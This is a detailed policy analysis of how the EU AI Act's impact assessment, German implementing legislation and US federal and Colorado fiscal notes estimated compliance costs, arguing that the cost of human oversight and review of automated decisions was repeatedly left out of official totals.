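Finally, the researchers subtracted the baseline. They ranked industries by how heavily they rely on data, reasoning that data-intensive industries already know how to manage it, and assumed that the best prepared could avoid half of the costs. As other industries caught up with the IT industry, the average saving would reach 36 per cent in 2025. That would lower the yearly cost from €29,277 to €18,629, which is 11 per cent of the system's price.

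A sector's reliance on data is a poor guide to how much human oversight it already has. On this measure, IT was fully prepared in 2020 and healthcare only 14 per cent as prepared. But a hospital where a radiologist checks every scan read by software has far more human oversight than a software company whose hiring tool rejects applicants unchecked.

### The Commission moves the cost to deployers

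The European Commission took the five figures from the study but did not add them together. It assigned them as follows:

- **Data, documentation and information.** The provider pays for these. They come to €10,780, which the Commission rounded to €10,000.
- **Robustness and accuracy.** The €10,733 applies only to companies that do not follow normal business practice, because every provider has to make a product that works.
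- **Human oversight.** The €7,764 is an operating cost for the deployer, "if at all", depending on how it uses the system.

The Commission then reduced the provider's share by about a third for work that providers would do anyway. This left €6,000 to €7,000 per system. The researchers had put the full cost of compliance at 17 per cent of the price of a system, and the Commission now put the provider's cost at "roughly 4-5%". (In fact €6,000 to €7,000 is between 3.5 and 4.1 per cent of €170,000.)

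The argument about robustness is partly right, because lenders will not keep paying for credit-scoring software that cannot predict who repays a loan. But the €10,733 also covers tests against people who try to fool or break into the system, and plenty of software sells well without such tests. If all providers already did this work, there would be little reason to require it by law.

It also makes sense to count the overseer's salary as a cost to the deployer. The Commission estimated it at "€5000 – €8000 per year", or around 0.1 FTE, and Article 26 of the final Act makes deployers responsible for assigning overseers. But Article 14 requires providers to design systems that people can oversee, and the €6,000 to €7,000 estimated for providers includes nothing for that engineering. The closest item is 25 hours, worth €800 before the deduction, for writing instructions that cover oversight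 among other things. One of the researchers' three unknowns was whether the law would force companies to redesign their systems, but the Commission's estimate includes no cost for a provider's redesign.

The Commission also changed how often providers pay. Renda and colleagues presented the whole €29,277 as a yearly cost. In the summary the Commission sent to its scrutiny board, the provider's €6,000 to €7,000 is a one-off cost and only the deployer's €5,000 to €8,000 recurs. Yet the provider's sum is based partly on €3,200 a year for a data officer, which would presumably continue after the first year.

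Even by the Commission's own estimates, oversight soon becomes the larger expense. Over five years, a system's provider pays €6,000 to €7,000 in total, while a company that uses the system pays €25,000 to €40,000 for oversight.

For small firms, the Commission compared the cost of compliance with the value a firm adds in a year, which is roughly its sales minus what it buys from other businesses. The average was €174,000 for small and medium-sized firms and €69,000 for those with fewer than ten employees. The Commission set these figures against a cost of €6,000 to €7,000 for firms that "develop or deploy" high-risk AI, but that is the cost to the provider. A firm that only uses the system would pay €5,000 to €8,000 every year, which is between 7 and 12 per cent of the average value added by firms with fewer than ten employees.

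### The amount missing from the total

To estimate the cost for the whole EU, the Commission started from forecasts that Europeans would invest between €30 billion and €65 billion in AI in 2025. Renda and colleagues had calculated these by taking global spending figures from two commercial market reports and multiplying them by an assumed European share of 22 per cent.

The Commission took 4 to 5 per cent of the higher forecast, which gave about €3 billion if the law covered all AI. Since it planned to regulate only high-risk systems, it had to guess how many there would be. Legislators had not yet agreed on the list of high-risk uses, but the Commission reasoned that these were exceptional cases and would make up no more than 5 to 15 per cent of the total. It concluded that compliance would cost between €100 million and €500 million. (Multiplying €3 billion by 5 and 15 per cent gives the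 narrower range of €150 million to €450 million.)

A note beneath the summary table explains that these amounts exclude human oversight, because that cost falls on the user and not the supplier.

The European Commission did not publish the missing amount, but its own inputs are enough for a rough calculation:

1. Investment of €65 billion, divided by €170,000 per system, makes about 382,000 systems.
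2. If 5 to 15 per cent are high-risk, the law covers between 19,000 and 57,000 of them.
3. At €7,764 each, overseeing them costs roughly €150 million to €445 million a year.

Adding this to the Commission's range would produce a total of €250 million to €945 million, about twice the official figure.

The calculation assumes that each system has one deployer. If customers pay €50,000 each, as in the researchers' example, €170,000 of spending represents 3.4 deployers, and the missing cost rises to between €500 million and €1.5 billion. The calculation also covers only the systems that Europeans buy or build in a single year. Companies have to oversee a system for as long as they use it, so if investment stayed level and systems lasted five years, the yearly cost would eventually be five times as high.

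Other corrections would lower the estimate of €150 million to €445 million. Some companies already oversee their systems properly, and if the researchers' 36 per cent deduction applied to oversight, the missing cost would be about €94 million to €283 million. Investment at the lower forecast of €30 billion would more than halve that range. These corrections are smaller than the ones that raise the estimate, so it is more likely to be too low than too high. However, it still rests on a guess of 0.1 FTE, which could be wrong by more than any correction in either direction.

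Renda and colleagues included oversight in their estimate that compliance would cost €347 million to €726 million in 2025 if a tenth of AI was high-risk. If their deduction for existing practice applied equally to all five requirements, oversight accounts for about €190 million of the higher figure. The Commission's total is lower because it covers three requirements instead of five, not because the Commission had found a cheaper way to comply.

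The Commission's exclusion of oversight costs is partly defensible, because it disclosed the exclusion and gave the cost per deployer in the text, so a careful reader could do the calculation above. The exclusion also did not change the ranking of its main options. Regulating all AI would require about €3 billion a year to oversee 382,000 systems, so it would remain much more expensive than regulating only the high-risk ones.

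The phrase "estimated maximum" in the table's title is harder to defend, because the total omits a cost estimated in the same document at up to €8,000 a year for each deployer. The Commission argued that its method gave a theoretical maximum because it assumed companies would have to take new measures for every requirement. Uncertainty about how many deployers would need to arrange oversight was not a good enough reason to leave the cost out, because the Commission also did not know how many systems would be high-risk, and it used a range for that number.

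### The scrutiny board's objections

Before the Commission can propose an important law, its internal Regulatory Scrutiny Board has to examine the impact assessment. The board met on 16 December 2020 to discuss the first draft of the AI Act's assessment and rejected it. It has published both of its opinions on the Act (Regulatory Scrutiny Board, 2021).

One of the Board's three main objections to the draft was that it did not make clear how large the costs would be for the kinds of AI the law would regulate, or whether those costs would keep small firms out of the market. The Board also asked what the law would cost public authorities, and whether companies would develop some high-risk AI outside Europe instead.

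Officials rewrote the section on costs and added comparisons with other EU rules. They cited a survey in which 40 per cent of small and medium-sized firms had spent more than €10,000 on complying with the GDPR in the first year, and noted that registering for value-added tax in every member state costs a company €80,000 to €90,000. These comparisons suggest that companies could bear a cost of €6,000 to €7,000, but they are not evidence that the figure is correct. The Commission admitted that the figures were not strictly comparable, since the GDPR figure is per company and the AI figure is per product.

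The Board accepted the second draft in March 2021 but still found that the report "does not clearly justify the presented cost levels" and did not give their sources. This made it hard to judge whether the costs would shut out small firms or newcomers. The Board told officials to explain their method and to discuss in detail where and why their figures differed from those of Renda and colleagues.

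According to the European Commission, officials then expanded an annex to provide this explanation. Because the opinion was positive, they did not have to resubmit the report. The Commission published its proposal about a month later, on 21 April.

Both of the Regulatory Scrutiny Board's opinions focus on fixed costs, which matter most to a small company bringing its first AI product to market. Neither mentions human oversight, although the cost table attached to the second opinion lists €5,000 to €8,000 per application as the only recurring cost of meeting the requirements.

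## Audits, quality systems and documentation in the EU estimates

The fixed costs that worried the Regulatory Scrutiny Board come largely from proving that a system complies. A provider of a high-risk system must document it, tell customers how it works and run a quality management system (written procedures that keep its products compliant). Before selling the system, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the legal requirements. Providers of hiring or credit-scoring software do this check themselves, while an outside certification body does it for some other systems.

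Renda and colleagues priced all of these duties, but the Commission carried only some of the prices into its totals for the EU.

| Item | Cost to the provider | How often | In the Commission's totals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | €4,390 per system | Yearly in the study, once in the Commission's version | Yes, less about a third |
| Information for users | €3,627 per system | The same | Yes, less about a third |
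| Outside review of documents | €3,000–7,500 per system | Once | Yes, where the law requires an outside check |
| New quality management system, including audits and a first product | €193,000–330,050 per company | Once | No, apart from the document review |
| Upkeep of that system | €71,400 per company | Yearly | No |

### Paperwork for each system

Most of the €4,390 for documentation is the salary of a part-time data officer. Businesses had told the researchers they would need one. The rest pays for 37 hours of staff time. About 15 of those hours go to describing how the finished system works, including how people should oversee it, and 13 go to protecting trade secrets. Keeping the datasets takes 23 minutes, although respondents to the Commission's consultation complained that storing so much data would be unworkable for many companies.

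The €3,627 for information covers 113 hours of work, including 30 hours for answering customers' questions. The researchers' initial list of what the law might require here included explaining an individual decision to the person affected and handing over the logs of that person's case, but neither task has an entry in the cost table. If 1,000 of the hypothetical lender's refused applicants asked for an explanation in a year, and each explanation took 15 minutes, the work would cost €8,000, more than twice the whole information budget. Article 86 of the final Act requires the deployer to supply such explanations.

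### Checks by an outside certifier

The study considered two kinds of outside check. In a type examination, the certifier tests a single product. Under full quality assurance, the certifier audits the company's quality management system and then reads the documents for each product.

A type examination would cost €23,000 per system, or €16,800 if the product already needs certification for other reasons. The higher figure consists of €4,800 for the provider's own preparation and €18,200 for 49 hours of the certifier's time. The €4,800 covers 150 hours, the time a manufacturer takes to prepare the documents for a laptop. The certifier would spend six hours on human oversight, two reading and four testing, which comes to €2,400 at the study's rate of €400 an hour. (The table gives €1,600, which does not fit its total.) Four hours is too short for the studies of real overseers that Langer and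 colleagues describe, so the test would probably be closer to a checklist.

The experts whom Renda and colleagues interviewed doubted that certifiers would offer type examinations for AI. Certifiers seldom examine medical software this way, because they cannot test it exhaustively and fear liability for any defect they miss. Yet the study's EU-wide estimate includes a type examination for every high-risk system, which adds €727 million in 2025 to the €726 million cost of meeting the requirements themselves.

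The Commission's total for outside checks was about €100 million, a seventh of the study's. Two assumptions explain the gap:

- **How many systems.** The study sent 10 per cent of all AI systems to a certifier. The Commission sent 5 per cent, because under its draft most providers of high-risk systems would check their own.
- **How much work.** The study's average price was about €18,700 per system. The Commission counted only the €3,000 to €7,500 for reading documents, which is one to two and a half days' work.

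The first change follows from the law the Commission was proposing. The second is harder to accept, because the certifier must also audit the quality management system. The Commission quoted a fee of €1,000 to €2,000 a day for that audit, but did not say how many days it would take and left the audit out of the total. The study's figures imply 21 to 42 days for a company with 100 employees, at a cost of €21,000 to €84,000.

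### Building a quality management system

The study's largest figures are based on the experience of one person, Koen Cobbaert, a health software specialist at Philips. He told the researchers what a company with 100 employees would pay to bring one medical device to market. The researchers then showed his numbers to a workshop, where six of the 11 people who answered a survey thought his numbers were the most realistic.

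| Item | Company without a quality system | Company upgrading one |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up or upgrading the system | €80,100–160,100 | €5,380 |
| Staff training | €1,600 | €1,070 |
| Outside audit of the system | €32,550–65,100 | €32,550–65,100 |
| Information security system | €30,000 | €30,000 |
| Outside audit of the security system | €32,550 | €32,550 |
| Documents about the quality system | €3,200 | €3,200 |
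| Documents about one product | €10,000–30,000 | €10,000–30,000 |
| Outside review of the product's documents | €3,000–7,500 | €3,000–7,500 |
| **Total, once** | **€193,000–330,050** | **€117,750–174,800** |
| Annual outside audit | €9,000 | €9,000 |
| "Oversight" | €62,400 | €62,400 |
| **Total, every year** | **€71,400** | **€71,400** |

(Anyone checking these numbers should know that the study prints the two column headings the wrong way round.)

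The €62,400 for "oversight" pays for a full-time employee to keep the quality system up to date, not for human oversight of an AI system. That is ten times the staff time the researchers allowed for overseeing one AI system. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since one quality system can serve all of a company's products. A company with ten AI systems would need equal staff time for both tasks.

The last column also mistakenly includes the €62,400 for this employee in the costs of companies that have a quality system. According to the study's text, those companies already pay for the employee. Without the €62,400, their yearly cost would be €9,000.

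The Commission left out the cost of setting up a quality system because it assumed that companies facing an outside check already had one. This is reasonable for makers of lifts or medical devices, which have needed certificates for years. For sellers of remote biometric identification, the Commission argued only that no customer would risk its reputation on a system without proper quality control. That is a guess, and the study included evidence against it for software companies, since new rules on medical devices had forced many of them to certify a quality system for the first time.

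The presumption also does not cover companies that check their own products. A start-up selling hiring software needs no outside certifier, but the Act still requires it to have a quality management system. If I remove the outside audits and reviews from the study's figures, a company with 100 employees would pay €124,900 to €224,900 once, and then €62,400 a year.

Nobody had counted how many such companies there were, but a thousand of them would spend between €125 million and €225 million on setting up. That is more than the low end of the Commission's estimate for the whole law, which was €100 million to €500 million.

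### The claim of €31 billion

*How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, July 2021) put the cost of the Act at €31 billion over five years. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* (Haataja and Bryson) calls a "high-profile US lobbyist". The estimate made headlines, and in September the study's researchers published a rebuttal, CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021).

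CEPS suspected that Mueller had taken the study's compliance cost, 17 per cent of a system's price, and applied it to everything Europeans would spend on AI from 2021 to 2025. The arithmetic fits. The study's higher forecast for those years adds up to €182 billion, and 17 per cent of that is €30.9 billion. Adding up the study's own yearly figures shows how much each assumption matters:

| Assumption | Total for 2021–2025 |
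|---|---|
| The requirements apply to all AI, and no company meets any of them yet | €31.3 billion |
| Companies already do some of the work | €24.2 billion |
| In addition, only 10 per cent of AI is high-risk | €2.4 billion |
| The same, with type examinations added | €4.4 billion |

Most of the gap comes from the share of AI that counts as high-risk. Mueller added up whole sectors, such as education and health, and argued that the law would classify more than a third of the economy as high-risk. CEPS replied that the law covers particular uses within a sector. In education, for example, it covers software that assesses students or decides who gets a place, but not all the software a school uses. CEPS is right about the law, but its own high-risk share of 10 per cent was also an assumption, and the study had called the real share unknown. Even at 35 per cent, the total after deducting existing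 work would be €8.5 billion.

The deduction for existing work takes off less than a quarter, but it caused the livelier debate. When a Commission spokesperson repeated to Tech Monitor that companies had to make their products robust and accurate anyway, Mueller answered that this would undermine the case for having the law. The spokesperson replied that fundamental rights and safety could not depend on companies' good will. The spokesperson's reply is the better argument, because competition rewards software that satisfies the customer, who is usually not the person the software rejects.

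Mueller's figure is too low in one respect, because it leaves out certification. Its dates were also too early. Renda and colleagues had assumed that the rules would take effect in 2022, but the high-risk requirements still did not apply to anyone when the five years ended.

Mueller also predicted that compliance costs would reduce AI investment by almost 20 per cent, and seems to have counted the 17 per cent as a loss across all AI spending. If only a tenth of AI is high-risk, and all compliance costs come out of development budgets, investment would fall by 1.7 per cent.

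### The claim of €400,000

Mueller's press release for the Center, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, warned of costs of up to €400,000 for a typical small or mid-sized company that "deploys" a high-risk system. CEPS objected that the study had given different numbers, and that Mueller had probably added €330,000 and €71,400 together. This objection is weak because the study also adds the two costs, giving a first-year total of €264,400 to €401,450 for a company with 100 employees and no quality system.

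CEPS had better support for its point that the figure applies only to providers, and in full only to those without a quality system. Set-up costs also depend on the number of employees. According to Tech Monitor, the Center's report applied the €400,000 to businesses with up to 50 employees or a turnover of €10 million. The study's formula for smaller companies treats roughly half of the set-up costs as fixed and scales the rest with staff numbers. The yearly €71,400 is the same for companies of any size.

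| Company | Highest first-year cost |
|---|---|
| 100 employees, new quality system, outside certification | €401,450 |
| 50 employees, new quality system, outside certification | about €319,000 |
| 50 employees, new quality system, checks its own product | about €231,000 |
| 50 employees, existing quality system, outside certification | about €202,000 |
| Any company that only uses the system | None of these costs |

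The third row covers the same costs as the second, except for outside audits and reviews. The fourth row falls to about €140,000 when the cost of the employee whom such a company already pays is excluded. A company in the last row still has to pay for human oversight.

Mueller calculated that €400,000 would consume about 40 per cent of the profits of a business with a turnover of €10 million, which implies a profit of €1 million. But most of the €400,000 is a one-off cost. From the second year, the annual cost of €71,400 would take about 7 per cent of that profit.

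Companies much smaller than Mueller's example could face higher costs relative to their size. By the study's formula, a provider with nine employees and no quality system would pay at least €176,000 in its first year if it needed outside certification, over two and a half times the €69,000 of value that the average company with fewer than ten employees adds in a year. The formula is crude, and a company of nine would be unlikely to hire a full-time quality manager, but even without one the cost would be about €113,000. When the Commission compared costs with the €69,000, it left out quality systems and concluded that the requirements would not keep small firms out of the market.

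### How a maximum became a minimum

People soon quoted the figures without their conditions. While Parliament was considering the law, Voss, one of its members, wrote in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* that a quality management system costs "at least €400,000". The request repeated the figure of 40 per cent of profits and attributed the €10 million turnover to the average small or medium-sized company, although the Commission put such a company's average value added at €174,000. Some of its other complaints, about the missing legal fees and the €32 wage, were fair. Intellera (2022) also based an estimate for small firms on the EU study, and warned that high compliance costs could easily cripple them.

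The numbers were still in use in March 2026, when legislators were negotiating the delay to the high-risk rules. In *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), who heads the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, argued for postponement and for lighter rules on machinery, medical devices and radio equipment. The article puts the €31 billion in its headline but does not explain it, and repeats the figures of 40 per cent of profits and a 20 per cent fall in AI investment.

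The article's main example is a company with 50 workers that makes an AI tool in one of these industries. It estimates an initial cost of €320,000 to €600,000, followed by up to €150,000 a year, and cites the EU study for the lower figure. That figure appears to be the study's €319,000, the highest cost for a company of 50 without a quality system, which already includes the first year's upkeep. According to the experts in the study, most established makers of medical devices have a quality system. For a company of 50 that has one, the study's range is €159,000 to €202,000, so the article's minimum is more than 50% higher than the study's maximum.

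The €600,000 figure comes from a 2025 study by the German AI Association. Bonefeld-Dahl cites three amounts from it: €300,000 in annual operating costs, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for personnel. They add up to €600,000, but that total includes annual operating costs, so not all of it is an initial cost.

The article also gives DIGITALEUROPE's own estimate that complying with the Act costs €3.3 billion a year. Renda and colleagues give the same number as their upper estimate for 2025, but for the whole world. Their figure for the EU is €726 million. The match may be a coincidence, since the article does not show how DIGITALEUROPE reached its total.

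### Germany's estimate

National governments have to appoint authorities to enforce the Act, and their laws for doing so come with their own cost estimates. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), a bill the German government sent to parliament in March, puts the cost to business at zero. The government reasoned that companies' duties come directly from the EU regulation, so the German law adds none.

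This accounting is correct and avoids counting the same duty under two laws, but it means that the German statement cannot fill the gaps in the EU estimate. In its comments on the bill, DIHK, the association of German chambers of commerce, called for realism about what companies would have to spend.

The bill estimates that public authorities will spend €49.0 million a year, plus a one-time €4.1 million. The federal states bear €33.1 million of the yearly cost, mostly for inspectors who will check AI in the products they already monitor. The ministry estimated the inspectors' cost by scaling up results from a survey of states that carry out about 76 per cent of this work.

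Germany needs far more staff to supervise the Act than the 1 to 25 full-time employees per member state that the Commission expected in 2021. Under the bill, the federal network agency needs 43 new posts and three other federal bodies need 26 between them, for a total of 69, not counting any staff in the states.

Germany's regulatory control council, an independent body that checks such estimates, raised no objection to the method. Its opinion, which Richter (2026), a state secretary at the digital ministry, forwarded to the cabinet, called the authorities' staffing needs especially uncertain and urged the federal statistical office to measure the costs soon. It also noted that the ministry had not described any benefits. (The council made a slip of its own. It gave €5.5 million as the network agency's one-off cost for software, more than the €4 million it reported for all federal authorities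 together. The bill says €3 million.)

The *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* was published in the Bundesgesetzblatt on 28 July 2026. The €49 million in the bill pays for officials who supervise other parties' AI. A German job centre that uses high-risk software to assess claims will also have to assign trained staff to oversee it, but the German estimate excludes their time because that duty comes from Article 26 of the EU Act.

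## Fiscal notes count only the government's own budget

A fiscal note leaves out costs to businesses, so it won't include what a private lender spends if it has to review its refusals. If a benefits agency has to do the same, the note should include the reviewers' time because they are on the public payroll. Yet when Congress in 2023 and Colorado in 2026 considered bills that promised people human review, both official estimates included the cost of writing guidance or rules but not the cost of the reviews.

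### One asterisk for the whole federal government

The Transparent Automated Governance Act, the Senate bill with the Medicaid example, would have let people appeal to a human when a federal agency used an automated system to decide against them. The main table in the Congressional Budget Office's *S. 1865, Transparent Automated Governance Act* (2023) consists almost entirely of zeros. For spending that Congress would have to approve, the table has an asterisk for 2023 to 2028, meaning between zero and $500,000, and "not estimated" for 2023 to 2033.

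The money was mainly for guidance and an auditors' report, because the office expected existing orders to satisfy most of the bill's requirements. It did not say which requirements, so it is unclear whether the office believed agencies already offered these appeals, or expected the guidance to describe the appeals and never considered who would hear them.

According to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, the White House would have had 270 days to write the guidance, and agencies another 270 days to carry it out. Officials would have been hearing appeals about a year and a half after the bill passed, well within the period that the asterisk covers, so timing does not explain the omission.

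The committee also found that nobody had comprehensive information on how federal agencies were using AI, so the budget office could not know how many decisions the bill covered, or how many of them a person already reviewed on request. "Not estimated" would have described the cost of the reviews better than a ceiling of $500,000. The estimate still has a reasonable defence, because people who lose a federal benefit can often appeal already, and the bill would add little work if an official rereads the file in those appeals.

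### Colorado expects to pay nothing

Colorado passed its first AI law, SB 24-205, in May 2024. The law covered AI used in important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, loans and health care, and it allowed people to appeal. Colorado Legislative Council Staff, the nonpartisan office that estimates the cost of bills for the state legislature, had published its first *Fiscal Note* (2024) on the bill on 12 April. The *Fiscal Note* concluded that the state needed no extra money. The only new work it foresaw was enforcement, in which state lawyers would look into complaints and the courts might hear a few more cases. It did not discuss whether state agencies used AI themselves.

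Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Final Fiscal Note* (2024) is dated 12 August, almost three months after the governor signed the law. It adds a paragraph saying that state agencies would have to spend more on "documentation, testing, and appeals" as they adopted AI. It gives no amount and leaves agencies to ask for money in later budgets.

The same document records a disagreement between the staff and the Judicial Department, which runs probation as well as the courts. The department wanted $673,957 and 7.6 FTE for the first year, mostly for probation. It thought the law applied to any work a computer did without a human, and that appeals would take up probation officers' time. The staff replied that the law's definition of AI was narrower, and that the law would not apply until 2026, which gave agencies time to check their systems and request money.

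In 2025 the staff explained their estimate of zero cost more fully. They said most of the state's systems for deciding who gets a benefit follow legal rules that people have programmed in, and do not use generative AI or similar technology. An example of such a rule-based system is software that compares a family's income with a legal limit.

Software that makes statistical predictions fits poorly into this division, because it is neither generative AI nor a legal rule turned into code. Probation's case management system may be an example, since it gives each person on probation a risk score. The courts' reading of the law was too broad if it covered everything a computer does, but their main example was sensible.

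### Half a post for the courts

The courts asked again in the next budget, this time for 7.0 full-time-equivalent staff. The legislature's Joint Budget Committee funded 0.5, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 25B-1008* (2025), although it had accepted that the law applied to the probation system. No other agency received money specifically for complying with the law.

In spring 2025 the law's sponsors, Senator Robert Rodriguez and Representative Brianna Titone, proposed a bill to delay and amend it. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25-318* (2025) counted eliminating the half post as a saving of about $65,000 a year, because the bill made clear that probation's software was not "high-risk". A Senate committee shelved the bill on 5 May, according to the final fiscal note, so the courts kept their half post.

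### The governor's $5 million

On 6 August 2025 Governor Jared Polis called the legislature back for a special session. Federal tax changes had left the state with a projected deficit of $783 million, and he put the AI law on the agenda as another expense to reduce. His order, printed in full in the Colorado Senate's *Senate Journal* (2025), warns that the law "inadvertently imposes high costs on the State, local governments, and covered businesses". It puts the cost to state agencies at nearly $5 million a year but gives no figure for local governments or businesses.

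Five million dollars was well under 1 per cent of the deficit. Still, the cost shaped what legislators could discuss, because the order allowed them to take up the AI law only to adjust or reduce its "fiscal and implementation impacts".

The state's budget director put the cost at $2.5 million to $5 million a year, and Polis mentioned as much as $6 million, according to the law firm Taft's *Colorado Gives Businesses Breathing Room Before AI Act Takes Effect*.

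Representative Titone was stunned by the range of $2.5 million to $5 million. In Denver7's *Colorado's AI regulations will be under the microscope during special legislative session*, Titone recalled that the 2024 fiscal note had required no appropriation and had shown very little impact on any agency, "not anywhere near $5 million".

The governor's office told the broadcaster that state agencies expected new work, and that the courts alone now expected to spend at least $1.4 million, twice their earlier prediction. It also said that because the law would not apply until two fiscal years after it passed, "it would not be typical to put in appropriations that far out".

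The second answer explains why the 2024 law came with no money, but not why the note had no estimate, because a budget office can publish a future cost before requesting the money. The courts had supplied a figure for fiscal year 2025–26, when the law was due to start, and the staff chose not to use it. Titone's account of the note is mostly right. The final version did include a sentence warning that agencies would spend more once they used AI, but a legislator could not have guessed from it that the governor would soon cite a figure of $5 million.

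### Repealing a $5 million law saves $67,000

In the special session, legislators proposed several ways to change the law, and the staff estimated how each would affect the state budget. If the law cost the state nearly $5 million a year, repealing it should have saved about that much.

| Bill | Effect on the 2024 law | Staff estimate for 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 25B-004, as introduced | Replaces it with disclosure duties and a right to challenge, covering more software | At least $7,057,796 |
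| HB 25B-1009 | Limits it to employment and public safety, and delays it to August 2027 | $0 |
| HB 25B-1008 | Repeals it, and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI | Saves $66,745 |
| SB 25B-008 | Repeals it, and affirms that existing consumer protections apply to AI | Cuts appropriations by $55,572 |
| SB 25B-004, as passed | Delays it to 30 June 2026 | $0 |

The savings are small because the staff compared each bill with the budget that the legislature had already approved, which they assumed contained the money needed to begin complying with the 2024 law. The only money in it for that purpose was for the courts' half post. Colorado Legislative Council Staff on HB 25B-1008 and Colorado Legislative Council Staff (2025) on SB 25B-008 therefore both calculated that abolishing the law would save the cost of that half post.

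Each fiscal note should count only what its bill changes, because otherwise the state would count the same cost several times when several bills amend the same law. But in Colorado, the cost of the original law never appeared in any note. In 2024 the staff left it to future budgets. In 2025 they assumed that the budget had accounted for it, while acknowledging that nearly all agencies had received no funding for it.

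Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 25B-1009* (2025) leaves about $6.4 million in agency requests out of its total. The Office of Information Technology, which runs many of the state's computer systems, said it would need $5.4 million a year and 33.0 FTE under the bill. The courts requested $839,000, partly to handle appeals, and the department that licenses professions requested $141,000. The fiscal note lists these requests under "Departmental Difference" and puts the cost at zero because the work came from the 2024 law, not the bill.

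### The note that counted people and minutes

The first fiscal note for SB 25B-004 is the only one of these Colorado notes that calculates the cost of individual cases. The bill covered "algorithmic decision systems", including software that only helps a person decide. Anyone affected would receive a list of 20 personal characteristics that had influenced the system, and could challenge inaccurate data.

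Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004* (2025) estimated that the bill would affect 71,000 people a year in the probation system. It assumed that 10 per cent of them would challenge the system's findings and that each challenge would take 90 minutes. The resulting 7,100 challenges would take 10,650 hours, or 6.0 FTE. Sending out the disclosures would take another 7.2 FTE, or about 11 minutes per person. Including a small amount of legal and technical support, the courts would need 14.1 FTE and $1.7 million a year.

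At the average cost of those posts, each challenge would cost about $100. The largest amount the asterisk in the federal estimate can represent would therefore pay for roughly 4,900 challenges over five years, with nothing left for the guidance or the auditors' report. Colorado expected more challenges than that from people on probation in a single year.

The note gives no source for the 10 per cent or the 90 minutes. The courts would need 3 FTE if 5 per cent of people made a challenge, and 12 if 20 per cent did. Correcting a wrong date of birth may take much less than 90 minutes, while reconsidering a whole decision may take more. But a legislator who doubts these assumptions can change them and recalculate the cost.

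The larger part of the estimate is harder to check. The Office of Information Technology would need 34.8 FTE and $5.4 million a year for at least 19 systems, including those that determine who is eligible for benefits. That is up to 1.8 FTE per system, 18 times what Renda and colleagues allowed for human oversight in the EU. The comparison is loose because these employees would also send disclosures and update contracts. The note gives no figure for how many of them would handle challenges.

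The estimate also left out agencies that run their own computers, such as the state's universities, because the staff had no time to ask them. When senators amended the bill the same day, Colorado Joint Budget Committee Staff's *JBC Staff Fiscal Analysis* (2025) added money for two more departments and put the total at $4.8 million in the first year and $7.1 million in the next.

Legislators never voted on whether to spend it. The Colorado Sun (2025) reports that by the evening of Sunday 24 August they seemed close to an agreement with consumer advocates and the technology industry, but the talks had failed by the next morning. Rodriguez gave up and reduced the bill to a postponement of the law. Titone withdrew as a sponsor and blamed large technology companies for refusing to accept liability. The state's own costs had helped to put the law on the agenda, but the newspaper does not list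 them among the reasons the talks failed.

The House passed the delay by 48 votes to 14 and the Senate by 29 to 3. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's final *SB 25B-004* (2025) put the delay's cost at zero and again told agencies to request any money they needed through the annual budget.

### The 2026 law pays for a lawyer

*Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the postponed law on 27 April 2026. The order, issued in a lawsuit brought by xAI, also covers any law that amends the original. It bars the attorney general from enforcing either one until the state has written its rules and the court has ruled. The attorney general, Phil Weiser, confirmed that the state would not enforce the original law that summer, according to *Colorado's AI Landscape*, by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Colorado therefore has no record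 of what complying with the 2024 law would have cost under enforcement.

Senators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May. It passed the Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, and the governor signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

Colorado Legislative Council Staff's preliminary *SB 26-189* (2026) put the cost at $120,596, to pay for 0.8 FTE of a state lawyer's time to consult the public and write the rules. A day later, the Department of Law said it needed only half as much time, according to Colorado Joint Budget Committee Staff's *JBC Staff Fiscal Analysis* (2026). Colorado Legislative Council Staff's revised *SB 26-189* (2026), dated 6 May, lowered the cost to $56,286 ($46,190 in pay and $10,096 in benefits and similar costs). The cost for the following year is zero. Colorado Joint Budget Committee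 Staff agreed in a second *JBC Staff Fiscal Analysis* (2026) that later amendments did not change the estimate.

The enacted law provides the same $46,190 to the Department of Law. It gives people who receive an unfavourable decision "an opportunity for meaningful human review and reconsideration", but only as far as is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have training, authority and enough information to understand what the software's output was meant for, where it is unreliable and which factors mainly produced it. The Colorado General Assembly also told the attorney general to clarify this right through rules by 1 January 2027, the day it takes effect.

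The fiscal note mentions the right to human review but includes no money for reviewers. The staff assumed that the Office of Information Technology's existing budget was enough, and that agencies would ask for more if court decisions or the new rules made it necessary. For the Judicial Department, they considered only lawsuits. They did not return to probation's risk scores, possibly because the new law does not list probation among the subjects it covers.

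This is hard to reconcile with the $7 million estimate from the previous August. SB 26-189 applies to technology that uses personal data and computation to produce a score, a recommendation or other information that helps someone decide. A rule-based benefits system seems to fit that description, although the staff thought in 2024 that the first law did not cover such systems. The new law also lists decisions about who qualifies for public benefits and who can renew them.

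There are good reasons why the new law should cost the state less than SB 25B-004 would have. An agency can post a general notice instead of contacting everyone beforehand. It has to send an individual explanation only to people who lose out, and does not have to list 20 characteristics. The law also defines a deployer as a person "doing business in Colorado", which is an odd description of a benefits office. It is similarly unclear what "commercially reasonable" means for an agency that sells nothing. (The staff did expect the law to reach state agencies, since they wrote that technology officials might have to help them comply.)

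These differences justify an estimate lower than $7 million, but they don't justify estimating $0 for the reviews. If state agencies used covered software in 10,000 decisions that went against people, then under the August 2025 assumptions 1,000 of those people would ask for a review, at a total cost of about $102,000. That is almost twice the total in the fiscal note, which would pay for about 550 reviews if the state spent none of it on writing rules. The number of refusals could also rise, because the federal law that caused the deficit requires states to check more often whether people still qualify for Medicaid.

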